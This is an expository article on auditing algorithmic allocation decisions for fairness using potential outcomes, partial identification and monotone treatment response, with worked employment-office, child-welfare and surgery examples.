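# Auditing personalised AI decisions with bounds: monotone treatment response and error rates that cannot be observed

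## What an audit of personalised decisions cannot observe

Public agencies, hospitals and companies use software to decide who gets scarce help, such as a place on a training course or a follow-up call from a nurse. An audit checks whether the system directs help to people who gain from it, and whether it does this equally well for different groups, such as younger and older people. But a person's gain depends on their outcome with the help and their outcome without it, and nobody can observe both.

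Suppose an employment office cannot coach every job-seeker, so it uses a system to score them and coaches those with high scores. An auditor wants to know whether the office coaches the same share of two groups, counting only the people whom coaching would get into work.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an Austrian profiling tool that could influence how caseworkers assign job-seekers to programmes, and whose predictions raised concerns about gender and citizenship bias. In an earlier pilot it also describes, randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that recommended a programme for each client based on the programme's estimated effect, but they largely ignored it.

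### Potential outcomes and response types

The office knows each person's group and some features x, such as work history or the score itself. The policy is the rule, usually learned from data, for deciding from these features who gets the intervention. Treatment means actually receiving it. The outcome is 1 if things turn out well, which here means having a job six months later, and 0 otherwise.

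Everyone has two potential outcomes: Y(0), the outcome without treatment, and Y(1), the outcome with it. The office sees Y(1) for the people it coaches and Y(0) for the rest, but never both for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of Holland's examples, a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and the score the same pupil would have got on the standard programme can never be observed. One can observe both outcomes for a light switch by flicking it both ways, assuming the room has not changed in between. Job-seekers are like the pupil, since nobody can undo six months of coaching and start again.

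Two potential outcomes with two values each make four kinds of people.

| | Y(1) = 0: no job with coaching | Y(1) = 1: job with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| **Y(0) = 0: no job without coaching** | Unaffected: no job either way | Responder: job only with coaching |
| **Y(0) = 1: job without coaching** | Harmed person: job only without coaching | Unaffected: job either way |

Coaching could harm a person by taking up time they could have spent on applications. Terms vary between papers. In *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019), the basis for this kind of audit, Kallus and Zhou call harmed people "anti-responders" and at first reserve "non-responder" for people who are unaffected, but their error rates put both groups in one class. Below, "non-responder" means anyone who is not a responder, including people who are harmed.

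### Error rates with no labels to check them against

With Z for the policy's decision (1 for treat) and A for the group, Kallus and Zhou define two rates for each group a:

TPR = P(Z = 1 | A = a, Y(1) > Y(0))

TNR = P(Z = 0 | A = a, Y(1) ≤ Y(0))

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's responders whom the policy treats. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of its non-responders whom the policy leaves untreated. The gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates. If the TPR is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, the gap is 0.2, and people in group 2 who need coaching to find work are coached less often than those in group 1.

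Both names come from the evaluation of ordinary classifiers, where the true label is usually observed eventually. A rain forecast can be checked against the day's weather, and taking an umbrella does not change whether it rains. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels, but it sees the label of every borrower it accepts and could in principle see them all by lending to everyone. For an intervention, the label is whether the person is a responder, and generally no decision reveals it, because even coaching everyone would show only Y(1), and responder status also depends on Y(0).

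### What a randomised trial leaves open

An auditor's best evidence is a trial in which a lottery decides who gets coaching. Both arms then have the same mix of people, apart from chance, so the job rate in the coached arm is the rate the whole population would have had with coaching. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, sets out this classical argument and its conditions, which are that people take the treatment they draw and that one person's treatment does not change another's outcome.

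Without a lottery, analysts often assume that, among people with the same features, who got treatment has nothing to do with their potential outcomes. This assumption, called ignorability, holds by design in a lottery but can easily fail in ordinary records. Liu and colleagues give the example of a caseworker who goes by a client's demeanour, which no database holds. The analyst also needs overlap, meaning that people with any given features must have had some chance of treatment and some chance of none.

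Under these conditions the data give two success rates for every x, one without treatment and one with it. The average effect given features, τ(x), is the second rate minus the first. We can calculate it without observing both outcomes for anyone, because the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages. Holland called this the statistical solution to the fundamental problem.

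The solution works only for averages. In the table of response types, the success rate without coaching is the total of the bottom row, which does not include responders, and the success rate with coaching is the total of the right-hand column. Since the four shares also add up to 1, there are three equations for four unknown shares, which leaves one share undetermined. τ(x) equals the share of responders minus the share of harmed people. Adding five responders and five harmed people per hundred, and taking five from each unaffected type, therefore changes neither τ(x) nor anything else that a trial can measure.

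Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, has a simple example, in which half the people succeed in either arm. These three populations of 100 would all produce that result:

| | Responders | Harmed people | Good outcome either way | Bad outcome either way |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody affected | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Half affected | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Everyone affected | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The treatment changes no one's outcome in the first population, while in the last it determines everyone's, helping some people and harming others. We could not distinguish the two populations even with a trial of a million participants.

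The ambiguity carries over to the audit. Suppose a group consists of two equal halves, each with 50% success in either arm, and the policy treats only the first half. If the treatment changes the outcome of everyone in the first half and nobody in the second, all the responders are in the treated half and the TPR is 1. If it changes outcomes only in the second half instead, the TPR is 0 and the TNR falls from two thirds to one third. The trial data are the same in both cases.

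Kallus and Zhou use a construction like this to prove their Proposition 1, which states that data of this kind do not in general determine the TPR or the TNR, even with ignorable treatment. The data do not determine the gaps between groups either, because the free share can vary independently in each group. If both groups looked like the one just described, the TPR gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

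Economists met this problem much earlier, when evaluating job training. Clements, Heckman and Smith showed in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* that even an ideal experiment generally identifies only a programme's mean impact, not the median or the distribution of impacts. Their exception is a model in which the programme has the same effect on everyone. This is of little use for a yes-or-no outcome, where a common effect could only be −1, 0 or 1, so the model cannot fit a success rate that rises from 0.40 to 0.60. As recently as 2023, *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* described it as commonly misunderstood that a randomised trial alone cannot determine the probability of benefit.

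Richer features can narrow the bounds but rarely reduce them to a single value. Kallus proves that the data determine the share of people whom a switch to treatment would harm only if, for almost every x, the features perfectly predict the outcome in at least one arm. If one more feature split the 50% population into people who always succeed and people who never do, the auditor would know that the treatment affected nobody, but social data do not predict who gets a job that well.

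### Ranges instead of single values

A quantity is identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would leave it only one possible value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes identification problems from sampling error, which shrinks as a study grows. Collecting more observations of the same kind does not solve an identification problem.

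For most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all or nothing. Partial identification means finding the range of values that the data and stated assumptions allow when they do not fix a single value. In the 50% population, the share of responders is between 0 and 0.5. It cannot be higher because every responder would fail without treatment, and only half of the population would do so.

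Bounds are sharp if no further analysis of the same data under the same assumptions could narrow them. The range from 0 to 0.5 is sharp because for each value in it we can construct a population, as in the table above, that has exactly that share of responders and matches the trial. A range from 0 to 0.8 would be correct but wider than necessary. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a range an outer region and notes that it is often easier to derive and sometimes enough, for example to determine whether a policy's effect is nonnegative. If an audit's sharp bounds on a gap include zero, equal treatment of responders is compatible with the evidence. Looser bounds may include zero only because the analyst did not narrow them as far as the data and assumptions allow.

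In the research programme he began in 1989, Manski starts with what can be inferred from the data under the weakest assumptions, then adds stronger ones step by step and reports how far each narrows the range. The inference becomes less credible as the assumptions get stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. One assumption that could be added is monotone treatment response, under which treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. *Monotone Treatment Response* (Manski, 1997) analyses this assumption.

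Other assumptions can remove the ambiguity altogether. In *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, Shahn and Madigan (2025) adapt a result by Wu and Mao. They look for a feature that is related to Y(0) but gives no further information about Y(1) once Y(0) is known. Among people who would fail without treatment, the chance of success with treatment is then the same at every level of the feature. The same is true among people who would succeed without treatment, though their chance may be different. Each level gives one equation in these two unknown chances, so two levels with different untreated success rates are enough to solve for both and then calculate the four response shares. Shahn and Madigan argue that the assumption could hold exactly only in unusual settings, and they recommend checking how the results change when it fails.

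### The running example

We now return to the employment office, using invented figures. Half of each group has a high score, and the policy coaches exactly that half. Before the system went live, the office ran a trial that assigned coaching by lottery among both high and low scorers. Group and score are the only features, and we assume the success rates are known exactly.

| Group | Score | Share of group | Policy's decision | Success rate without coaching | Success rate with coaching | τ(x) |
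|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | High | 0.50 | Coach | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Low | 0.50 | Do not coach | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | High | 0.50 | Coach | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Low | 0.50 | Do not coach | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The policy coaches the same share of both groups, so comparing coaching rates reveals no disparity. The last column shows that in group 1 the average effect is four times as large among high scorers as among low scorers, while in group 2 it is the same for both. The score seems to identify the people who gain in group 1 but to do no better than chance in group 2. Kallus and Zhou warn that features can predict response better in one group than in another, and that gaps can then arise even under a policy that treats the people with the highest τ(x), which is the efficient way to use a limited number of places.

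Yet τ(x) does not determine how many people are responders. Among 100 low scorers in group 2, coaching might help 10 and harm nobody. Or it might help 25 and harm 15, while 15 find work either way and 45 do not find work either way. In both cases, 30 people find work without coaching and 40 with it, but the policy passes over 10 responders in the first case and 25 in the second.

The score also cannot serve as the special feature that Shahn and Madigan require. In group 1, solving their two equations gives a probability of −0.1 that coaching brings a job to someone who would otherwise have none. In group 2, it gives a probability of 1.1 that someone who would have found a job anyway also finds one with coaching. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the trial results rule out the assumption for this feature in both groups.

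## Choosing which error rate to audit

Even a trial cannot determine the TPR exactly, because the TPR depends on both potential outcomes of the same person. Other measures of fairness depend on one potential outcome, or only on averages, so a trial determines them exactly. That is a good reason to use them, but they measure different things, and in the employment office they differ on which group is worse off.

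All the measures compared here concern a person's outcomes with and without treatment, holding the person's group fixed. Counterfactual fairness instead concerns whether a decision would change if the person's race or another protected attribute were different. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) derives bounds for counterfactual fairness.

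### People in need and people who would respond

Child-welfare agencies use software to score calls to their hotlines, and staff decide which calls to investigate. An investigation can prevent the harm that the score is meant to predict, so past records understate the risk in families that the agency helped. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, therefore proposed judging such tools against Y(0), the outcome without intervention. Applied to a policy's decisions, their proposal gives the need-based rate, which is the share treated among people who would have a bad outcome if untreated:

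need-based rate = P(Z = 1 | A = a, Y(0) = 0)

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, call this the opportunity rate. In their example it is the probability that a pupil who would fail without a tutor gets one. (Both papers code the bad outcome as 1. Here 1 remains the good outcome.)

A tutoring example from Coston and colleagues shows how auditing a tool against observed outcomes can mislead. Every tutored pupil passes the exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A tool that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will flag some boys who then pass because they were tutored. In an audit against exam results, these boys would count as false alarms, and the tool would appear unfair to boys.

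The mistake can have serious consequences. Coston and colleagues used over 30,000 hotline calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to train one model on all observed outcomes and another to predict what would happen without an investigation. At the agency's existing investigation rate, the first model would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which the authorities later placed the child outside the home. The second would have flagged 73% of those cases for investigation.

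The need-based rate is easy to calculate from a trial. If m₀(x) is the success rate without treatment among people with features x, then

need-based rate = E[Z · (1 − m₀(x)) | A = a] / E[1 − m₀(x) | A = a]

The formula does not use outcomes with treatment. In group 1 of the running example, 60% of high scorers and 80% of low scorers would have no job without coaching. The policy coaches the high scorers, so the rate is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. In group 2 it is 0.30/0.65, or 0.46. These figures do not depend on MTR. The office could measure them by letting the system pick people for a month, coaching nobody, and checking what share of the people still without a job it had picked, but no such experiment would reveal the TPR.

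The need-based rate does not account for whether the help would work. This is appropriate in some settings. Mishler and colleagues point out that child-welfare staff must respond whenever a child is in apparent danger, whatever the chance that an intervention will succeed. A coaching programme has no obvious duty of that kind. If it coaches someone who will be out of work either way, it uses up a place without producing a job, yet the need-based rate still counts this as a success because the person was in need. Coston and colleagues say that their measures are most relevant where staff want to intervene in the riskiest cases, and that targeting the most responsive cases requires different measures.

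To see how much this matters for the office, we assume for the moment that MTR holds, meaning that coaching harms nobody. The share of responders among people with features x is then τ(x), and the rest follows from the success rates. (The section on bounds from a randomised trial gives the general derivation.) The table covers 200 people from each group, 100 with high scores and 100 with low scores.

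| Response type, under MTR | Group 1: coached / total | Group 2: coached / total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responder | 20 / 25 (0.80) | 10 / 20 (0.50) |
| No job either way | 40 / 115 (0.35) | 50 / 110 (0.45) |
| Job either way | 40 / 60 (0.67) | 40 / 70 (0.57) |
| Everyone | 100 / 200 (0.50) | 100 / 200 (0.50) |

The top row gives the TPRs, 0.80 for group 1 and 0.50 for group 2, a gap of 0.30 in favour of group 1. The need-based rate pools the top two rows, which gives 60 of 140 people in group 1 and 60 of 130 in group 2, a gap of about −0.03. This gap slightly favours group 2 because people in need who would not find work even with coaching outnumber the responders by more than four to one in both groups, and the policy coaches more of them in group 2.

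An auditor who reports only the need-based rate would thus tell the office that there is almost no disparity, and that the little there is disadvantages group 1. That conclusion would not depend on MTR, but it would leave out the half of group 2's responders whom the policy passes over. The TPR accounts for them directly, but without MTR the trial gives only a range for it.

### Equal treatment within every response type

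Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, start from the idea that a decision-maker should not discriminate between people whom the decision would affect in the same way. A policy satisfies principal fairness if, within each of the four response types, it treats the same share of every group. This is stricter than requiring an equal TPR, which concerns only responders. In the table above, the office fails this test for all three types that exist under MTR. It coaches a larger share of group 1 among responders and among people who would find a job anyway, and a larger share of group 2 among people who would not find one even with coaching.

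Imai and Jiang show how principal fairness differs from the need-based rate with invented figures for a judge who detains or releases people before trial. Detention is the treatment and a new crime is the bad outcome. In both groups the judge detains 80% of those who would offend regardless, half of those who would offend only if released, half of those who would offend only if detained, and 20% of those who would never offend, so principal fairness holds exactly. Yet among all who would offend if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 people in group A (66%) and 160 of 260 in group B (62%). The rates differ because the judge detains those who would offend regardless most often, and they make up a larger share of the people who would offend if released in group A than in group B.

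So a gap in the need-based rate can appear even when the policy treats every response type equally. The TNR has the same weakness because it pools three types whose proportions may differ between groups. Imai and Jiang show that the need-based rate avoids this problem if, among people with the same Y(0), Y(1) is unrelated to group. They expect this condition to fail in many settings.

Principal fairness separates the types cleanly, but it is harder to identify from data. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) prove in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* that neither observational nor experimental data identify it in general. Imai and Jiang can evaluate it only by assuming both MTR and ignorability. Their MTR inequality is reversed because their outcome 1 is bad. Mishler and colleagues say this difficulty with identification is why criteria like theirs cannot condition on both potential outcomes.

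### Equal treatment at equal average effect

Plecko and Bareinboim propose benefit fairness, a criterion that does not depend on response types. It requires the policy to treat the same share of each group among people with the same average effect τ(x). A trial identifies τ(x) without assuming MTR, so it is enough to determine whether a policy is benefit-fair.

When places are scarce, the criterion's rule is to treat people in descending order of τ(x) and, if there are too few places for everyone at the cutoff, to draw lots with the same chance for each group. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no policy using the same features and the same number of places produces more good outcomes. They also checked how doctors had used mechanical ventilation among 50,827 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. When the patients were ranked by estimated benefit and divided into tenths, doctors had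 ventilated a smaller share of women than of men in every tenth. The data came from hospital records, not a trial, so the finding depends on ignorability.

The employment office passes this test trivially, because no value of τ(x) occurs in both groups and so there is nothing to compare. The policy is also efficient, since the office coaches everyone with an effect of 0.20, gives the remaining places to people with an effect of 0.10, and coaches nobody with an effect of 0.05. Under MTR, the office still misses half the responders in group 2 and a fifth of those in group 1.

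Plecko and Bareinboim constructed a case with the same tension and side with the policy. A clinical team must decide which cancer patients to operate on, knowing only each patient's sex and illness severity w, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the model, the chance of surviving two years is 1/2 − w/5 without surgery and 1/2 + 2w/15 with it, so surgery raises that chance by w/3 for both sexes. Surgery harms nobody in the model, so MTR holds and w/3 is also the share of patients at severity w whom surgery would save.

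Men in this example tend to be more severely ill, because regular screening finds women's cancers earlier. The density of severity is 2w for men and 2(1 − w) for women. The team operates when w is above 1/2, which covers three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women. To find the TPR for each sex, multiply the share saved at each severity by the density, then compare the total above 1/2 with the total over all severities:

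Men saved by the policy: ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of (w/3)(2w) dw = 7/36

Men whom surgery could save: ∫ from 0 to 1 of (w/3)(2w) dw = 8/36

Women saved by the policy: ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of (w/3) · 2(1 − w) dw = 1/18

Women whom surgery could save: ∫ from 0 to 1 of (w/3) · 2(1 − w) dw = 2/18

The TPR is therefore 7/8 for men and 1/2 for women, although the team applies one cutoff to everyone and the benefit at each severity is the same for both sexes.

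Plecko and Bareinboim count this against the TPR as a standard for decisions. The team cannot tell which patients surgery would save, so it can only go by severity, and it treats men and women of the same severity alike. MTR would let the team calculate 7/8 and 1/2, but it could not use those numbers to choose patients. They conclude that MTR is "not really necessary" and often does not help the decision-maker even when it is true. They add that the known risks of surgery make MTR doubtful in a real case like this one.

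To equalise the TPRs in their model with the same number of operations, the team would have to operate on men above a severity of about 0.65 and on women above about 0.35, which would bring both TPRs to 0.72. If half the patients are men, surgery would then save about 120 of every 1,000 patients instead of 125. This would also violate benefit fairness, because a man with severity 0.6 would go without surgery while a woman with severity 0.4, who stands to gain less on average, would have it.

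### What a gap among responders reveals

Benefit fairness takes the features as given, and Kallus and Zhou object to this because the agency usually chooses them. If those features predict response badly in one group, the agency therefore cannot excuse the resulting gap by saying that it made the best use of what it knew. The TPR gap shows which group's needs the chosen features fail to detect.

The surgery example supports them more than one might expect. Whether surgery saves a patient in the model depends on severity and on resilience, which the team does not measure. If it did, it could operate on exactly the patients whom surgery would save, about 167 per 1,000, and would need only a third as many operations. The severity rule misses 42 of these patients, 28 women and 14 men, even though women make up only a third of those whom surgery could save. Benefit fairness gives the team no reason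 to look for the missed patients. Moving the cutoffs apart to equalise the TPRs would lose about 5 lives per 1,000, whereas better measurement could save up to 42.

Kallus and Zhou also offer a moral argument for counting responders. They draw on the legal scholar Matthew Adler's theory of "claims across outcomes", under which a person has a claim to an intervention if they stand to gain from it. If one group has a lower TPR, the policy satisfies a smaller share of that group's valid claims. A TNR gap raises the lesser complaint that the policy treats one group's non-responders more often, using places that could have gone to responders.

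Kallus and Zhou present their measures mainly as a way to assess disparities, not as a case for separate cutoffs, and they do not say that every gap calls for correction. A gap can arise from differences in how much the groups gain, as well as from poor features. In the surgery example, severity is just as informative about a woman as about a man with the same severity, but surgery would save 2/9 of the men and only 1/9 of the women. They argue that the reason for such a difference matters. Coaching may do less for one group because employers discriminate against its members, which remains a problem. It may also do less because they look for work in fields where they lack the required skills and job-search advice is of little use, which may not be unfair. The TPR cannot distinguish these cases, so an auditor who finds a gap still has to ask what causes it.

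### Dawid's objection to joint counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid rejects quantities like the TPR on more basic grounds. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), he argued that nobody can test assumptions about counterfactual outcomes, though conclusions may be sensitive to them. He considered counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of a treatment. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he extended this concern to algorithmic fairness, describing the idea that it needs a counterfactual understanding as a possible danger.

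In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) argue against a proposal by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl to choose treatments by the probability that they benefit or harm the patient. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Under standard decision theory, the doctor should treat, because more patients recover with treatment. A trial alone puts the share who benefit between 0.28 and 0.49 and the share harmed between 0 and 0.21. For one group of patients, Mueller and Pearl combine the trial with records of patients who chose their own treatment, which fixes the shares at 0.49 and 0.21. A cautious doctor who requires benefit to be at least three times as likely as harm would then withhold the treatment, and only 21% of these patients would recover. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023)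 likewise argue that when the outcome is death, choosing treatments this way will in general lead to more deaths. Theoretical work on the approach continues, as in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026).

This is a strong argument about how to choose treatments, but an audit does not have to choose them. The office can keep allocating places by τ(x), as Dawid and Senn recommend, while an auditor examines which group's responders it misses, so the audit does not cause anyone to lose a job.

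The complaint about untestable assumptions applies to an audit that reports TPRs of 0.80 and 0.50 as facts, because those figures rest on MTR. An audit can answer the complaint by reporting only the bounds that the data and the stated assumptions support. Dawid and Senn derive such bounds themselves. Their range of 0.28 to 0.49 follows from the two recovery rates alone and allows for any relationship between the two potential outcomes.

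Dawid and Senn argue that a pair of potential outcomes really exists only in a fully deterministic world. Bounds do not answer this philosophical point. If there is no fact about whether an uncoached person would have found work with coaching, there is no true TPR for the range to contain. An auditor who accepts this can still use the need-based rate and benefit fairness, because both can be defined entirely by success rates measured in a trial, without reference to what would have happened to any one person.

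## What the deployed system's own records can show

Many agencies never run a trial and have only the system's own records, which contain each person's features, the decision, and the outcome under that decision. Because treatment was not assigned at random, treated and untreated people may differ in ways the records do not capture.

Molinari recounts that Manski first studied the problem in a setting without treatment. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know what share will have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of them. The true share must lie between what it would be if none of the missing people had homes and what it would be if all of them did. Unobserved potential outcomes are missing in the same way, so the same reasoning gives bounds on the effect of a treatment.

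### Worst-case bounds on an average effect

Suppose a programme treats half of a population, and 60% of the treated people and 40% of the untreated people have a good outcome. We know nothing about how the programme chose whom to treat.

If everyone were treated, the half who actually got treatment would contribute 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 to the success rate. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.50, so the success rate with treatment is between 0.30 and 0.80. If nobody were treated, the untreated half would contribute 0.20 and the other half again anything from 0 to 0.50, so the success rate without treatment is between 0.20 and 0.70. The average effect is the difference between the two rates:

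Lowest: 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40

Highest: 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

These bounds are sharp. The missing outcomes in the two rates belong to different people, so both rates can reach their extremes at once.

Without any data, the average effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Records of this kind halve that range, to a width of 1, whatever share of people the programme treats. Molinari points out that the remaining range always includes zero. An agency therefore cannot tell from its records alone, however many it collects, whether its programme does more good than harm.

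### What monotone treatment response adds

In his 1997 article, Manski allowed for several treatments ordered by intensity, such as zero, five or ten coaching sessions. MTR then requires that no person would do worse with a more intensive treatment than with a less intensive one. It does not restrict who gets which treatment or require people to respond alike. For each person, Manski works out which missing outcomes are compatible with the observed outcome and the assumption, then adds up the results over the population.

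With one treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, there are only four kinds of record.

| Decision | Observed outcome | Missing outcome | Possible values | Possible values under MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Good | Y(0) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Treated | Bad | Y(0) | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Untreated | Good | Y(1) | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Untreated | Bad | Y(1) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

MTR fills in two of the four rows. Someone who failed with treatment would also have failed without it, and someone who succeeded without treatment would also have succeeded with it. In the example, treated people who failed make up 20% of the population, so the success rate without treatment is now at most 0.50. Untreated people who succeeded make up another 20%, so the success rate with treatment is now at least 0.50. The average effect now lies between 0 and 0.60.

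The upper bound is unchanged because it comes from a population in which treatment harms nobody. In that population, every treated person would have failed without treatment, and every untreated person would have succeeded with it. The lower bound of zero comes from the assumption alone, so an agency that assumes MTR cannot use this range as evidence that its programme is harmless. The agency's records could never contradict MTR either, because a treatment that changed nobody's outcome could have produced the same records.

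MTR also gives information about treatments that nobody received, which will matter for a system that never treats certain kinds of people. Suppose the programme gave its participants ten sessions and everyone else none, and the agency asks what the success rate would be if everyone had five. Without assumptions, the rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Under MTR, the people who succeeded with no sessions would also succeed with five, so the rate is at least 0.20. The people who failed with ten would also fail with five, so the rate is at most 0.80.

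### Assumptions about who gets treated

An assumption about selection can also narrow the range. Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, proposed monotone treatment selection, which assumes that the people who got the treatment would on average do at least as well as the others if both groups were treated, and also if neither was. This assumption suits schooling if people who would earn more at any level of education also tend to stay in education longer.

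Monotone treatment selection is easily confused with MTR. In *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, Manski and Pepper (2008) warn that a phrase like "response is monotone" can have two meanings. MTR compares one person's outcomes under different treatments, while monotone treatment selection compares different people's average outcomes under the same treatment. For example, coaching could help everyone who receives it and still go mainly to people with poor prospects.

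In the example, monotone treatment selection implies that the untreated people would have succeeded at a rate of at most 0.60 if treated, and the treated people at a rate of at least 0.40 if untreated. The average effect is then at most 0.20, the difference between the two observed rates. If monotone treatment response also holds, the average effect is between 0 and 0.20.

Many public systems are meant to find people in difficulty, and for these systems the assumption may have to be reversed. If the treated people would on average do no better than the others under either treatment, both inequalities flip and the average effect is at least 0.20, which makes the range 0.20 to 0.60. The observed difference is now a lower bound on the effect instead of an upper bound, so an auditor who gets the direction wrong will exclude nearly every value that could be true.

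The reversed version seems right for free school lunches in the United States. Gundersen, Kreider and Pepper (2011), in *The impact of the National School Lunch Program on child health*, studied 2,693 eligible children. Families whose children got the lunches were nearly 14 percentage points more likely to be food insecure, although it is hard to see how free lunches could cause that. The bad outcome is coded as 1, so a negative effect means the lunches help. Without assumptions about selection, the effect on food insecurity lies between −0.514 and 0.486. If recipients were on average no better off than non-recipients to begin with, the upper bound falls to 0.136, the observed difference.

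Gundersen and colleagues narrowed the range further with monotone instruments, a wider class that includes monotone treatment selection. A monotone instrument is a recorded feature for which average potential outcomes move in a known direction as the feature changes, even if the size of the change is unknown. For example, children at schools without the lunch programme are mostly at private schools and are presumably no worse off on average than eligible children, while school dropouts are presumably no better off. Neither group gets the lunches, so their records show outcomes without treatment. Food insecurity was 33.7% in the first group and 41.0% among dropouts, so the rate for eligible children without lunches should lie in between. Without these instruments, the data could establish only that the rate lay between 6.8% and 81.1%.

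Using household income as a further instrument, along with the assumption about selection, Gundersen and colleagues estimate that the effect lies between −0.090 and −0.014. Adding MTR lowers the upper end to −0.023, but without it the 90% confidence interval includes zero. Parents also under-report receiving the lunches. About 74% said their children got them, while administrative figures imply 89%. Allowing for this widens the range to −0.158 to 0.037, and the researchers can conclude that the lunches reduce food insecurity only if they add MTR. They consider MTR credible for food insecurity but less so for obesity, because school lunches may also add fat to a child's diet.

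Monotone instruments do not always help this much. Manski and Pepper found in 1998 that using test scores as a monotone instrument for wages narrowed the range very little unless they also assumed monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection. A monotone instrument has no effect if the worst-case bounds already rise with it.

A software log avoids the parents' reporting errors, at least for the decision itself. But it may record only that the system offered someone a place, not whether they attended.

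### The employment office without its trial

Suppose the employment office never ran its trial and has only its own records. The policy coaches every high scorer and no low scorer, so half of the success rates in the running example are missing.

| Group | Score | Policy's decision | Success rate without coaching | Success rate with coaching |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | High | Coach | not observed | 0.60 |
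| 1 | Low | Do not coach | 0.20 | not observed |
| 2 | High | Coach | not observed | 0.50 |
| 2 | Low | Do not coach | 0.30 | not observed |

The score alone determines who is coached, so among people with the same score, nothing missing from the records can have influenced both the decision and the outcome. This rules out unobserved confounding, the usual worry for analysts, and ignorability holds trivially. However, the office's records lack overlap. They contain no uncoached high scorers or coached low scorers for comparison, and another ten years of records would not add any.

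We can bound the TPR in group 1 by considering 100 of its members. The 50 high scorers were all coached, and 30 found a job while 20 did not. None of the 50 low scorers were coached, and 10 found a job while 40 did not. A responder would find a job only if coached, so any responders must be among the 30 coached people who found a job and the 40 uncoached people who did not, and each of those 70 may or may not be a responder.

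The TPR is 1 if some of the 30 are responders and none of the 40 are, and 0 if the reverse is true. It can also take any value in between. The same holds for group 2, so the gap can be anything from −1 to 1.

The bounds on the TNR are a little tighter because the records show with certainty that some people are non-responders. The 10 low scorers who found a job without coaching are non-responders, so there are between 10 and 50 uncoached non-responders. The 20 high scorers who had no job despite coaching are also non-responders, so there are between 20 and 50 coached non-responders.

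Lowest TNR: 10 / (10 + 50) = 0.17

Highest TNR: 50 / (50 + 20) = 0.71

In group 2, where 25 coached people found no job and 15 uncoached people found one, the TNR is between 15/65, or 0.23, and 50/75, or 0.67. The TNR gap could then be anywhere from −0.50 to 0.48.

MTR narrowed the range for the average effect, but it changes neither the TPR bounds nor the TNR bounds. The table of four kinds of record shows why. MTR fills in the missing outcome for treated people who failed and for untreated people who succeeded. Both groups are already known to be non-responders, so MTR adds only that coaching does not harm them. It does not settle whether any of the 70 possible responders is in fact a responder. Whatever the figures, MTR can never narrow the TPR or TNR bounds that come from a system's own records alone.

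### The need-based rate from the same records

MTR does raise the lower bound on the need-based rate, the share coached among people who would have no job without coaching. In group 1, the records show that 40 uncoached people were in need, but not how many of the 50 coached people were. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 0, if none were, to 50/90, or 0.56, if all were. Under MTR, the 20 coached people who found no job would not have found one without coaching either. At least 20 coached people were then in need, so the rate is at least 20/60, or 0.33.

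Group 2 has 35 uncoached people in need, so its rate lies between 0 and 50/85 (0.59). Under MTR, the 25 people who stayed out of work despite coaching raise the lower bound to 25/60 (0.42). To bound the gap, we subtract one group's upper bound from the other's lower bound.

| Assumptions | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 to 0.56 | 0 to 0.59 | −0.588 to 0.556 |
| MTR | 0.33 to 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.59 | −0.255 to 0.139 |
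| MTR, and high scorers have prospects at least as good as low scorers | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.50 | −0.167 to 0.083 |
| MTR, and high scorers have prospects no better than low scorers | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.59 | −0.088 to 0.056 |
| Trial result, for comparison | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.033 |

MTR shortens the range for the gap by almost two thirds, but the office still cannot tell which group is worse off.

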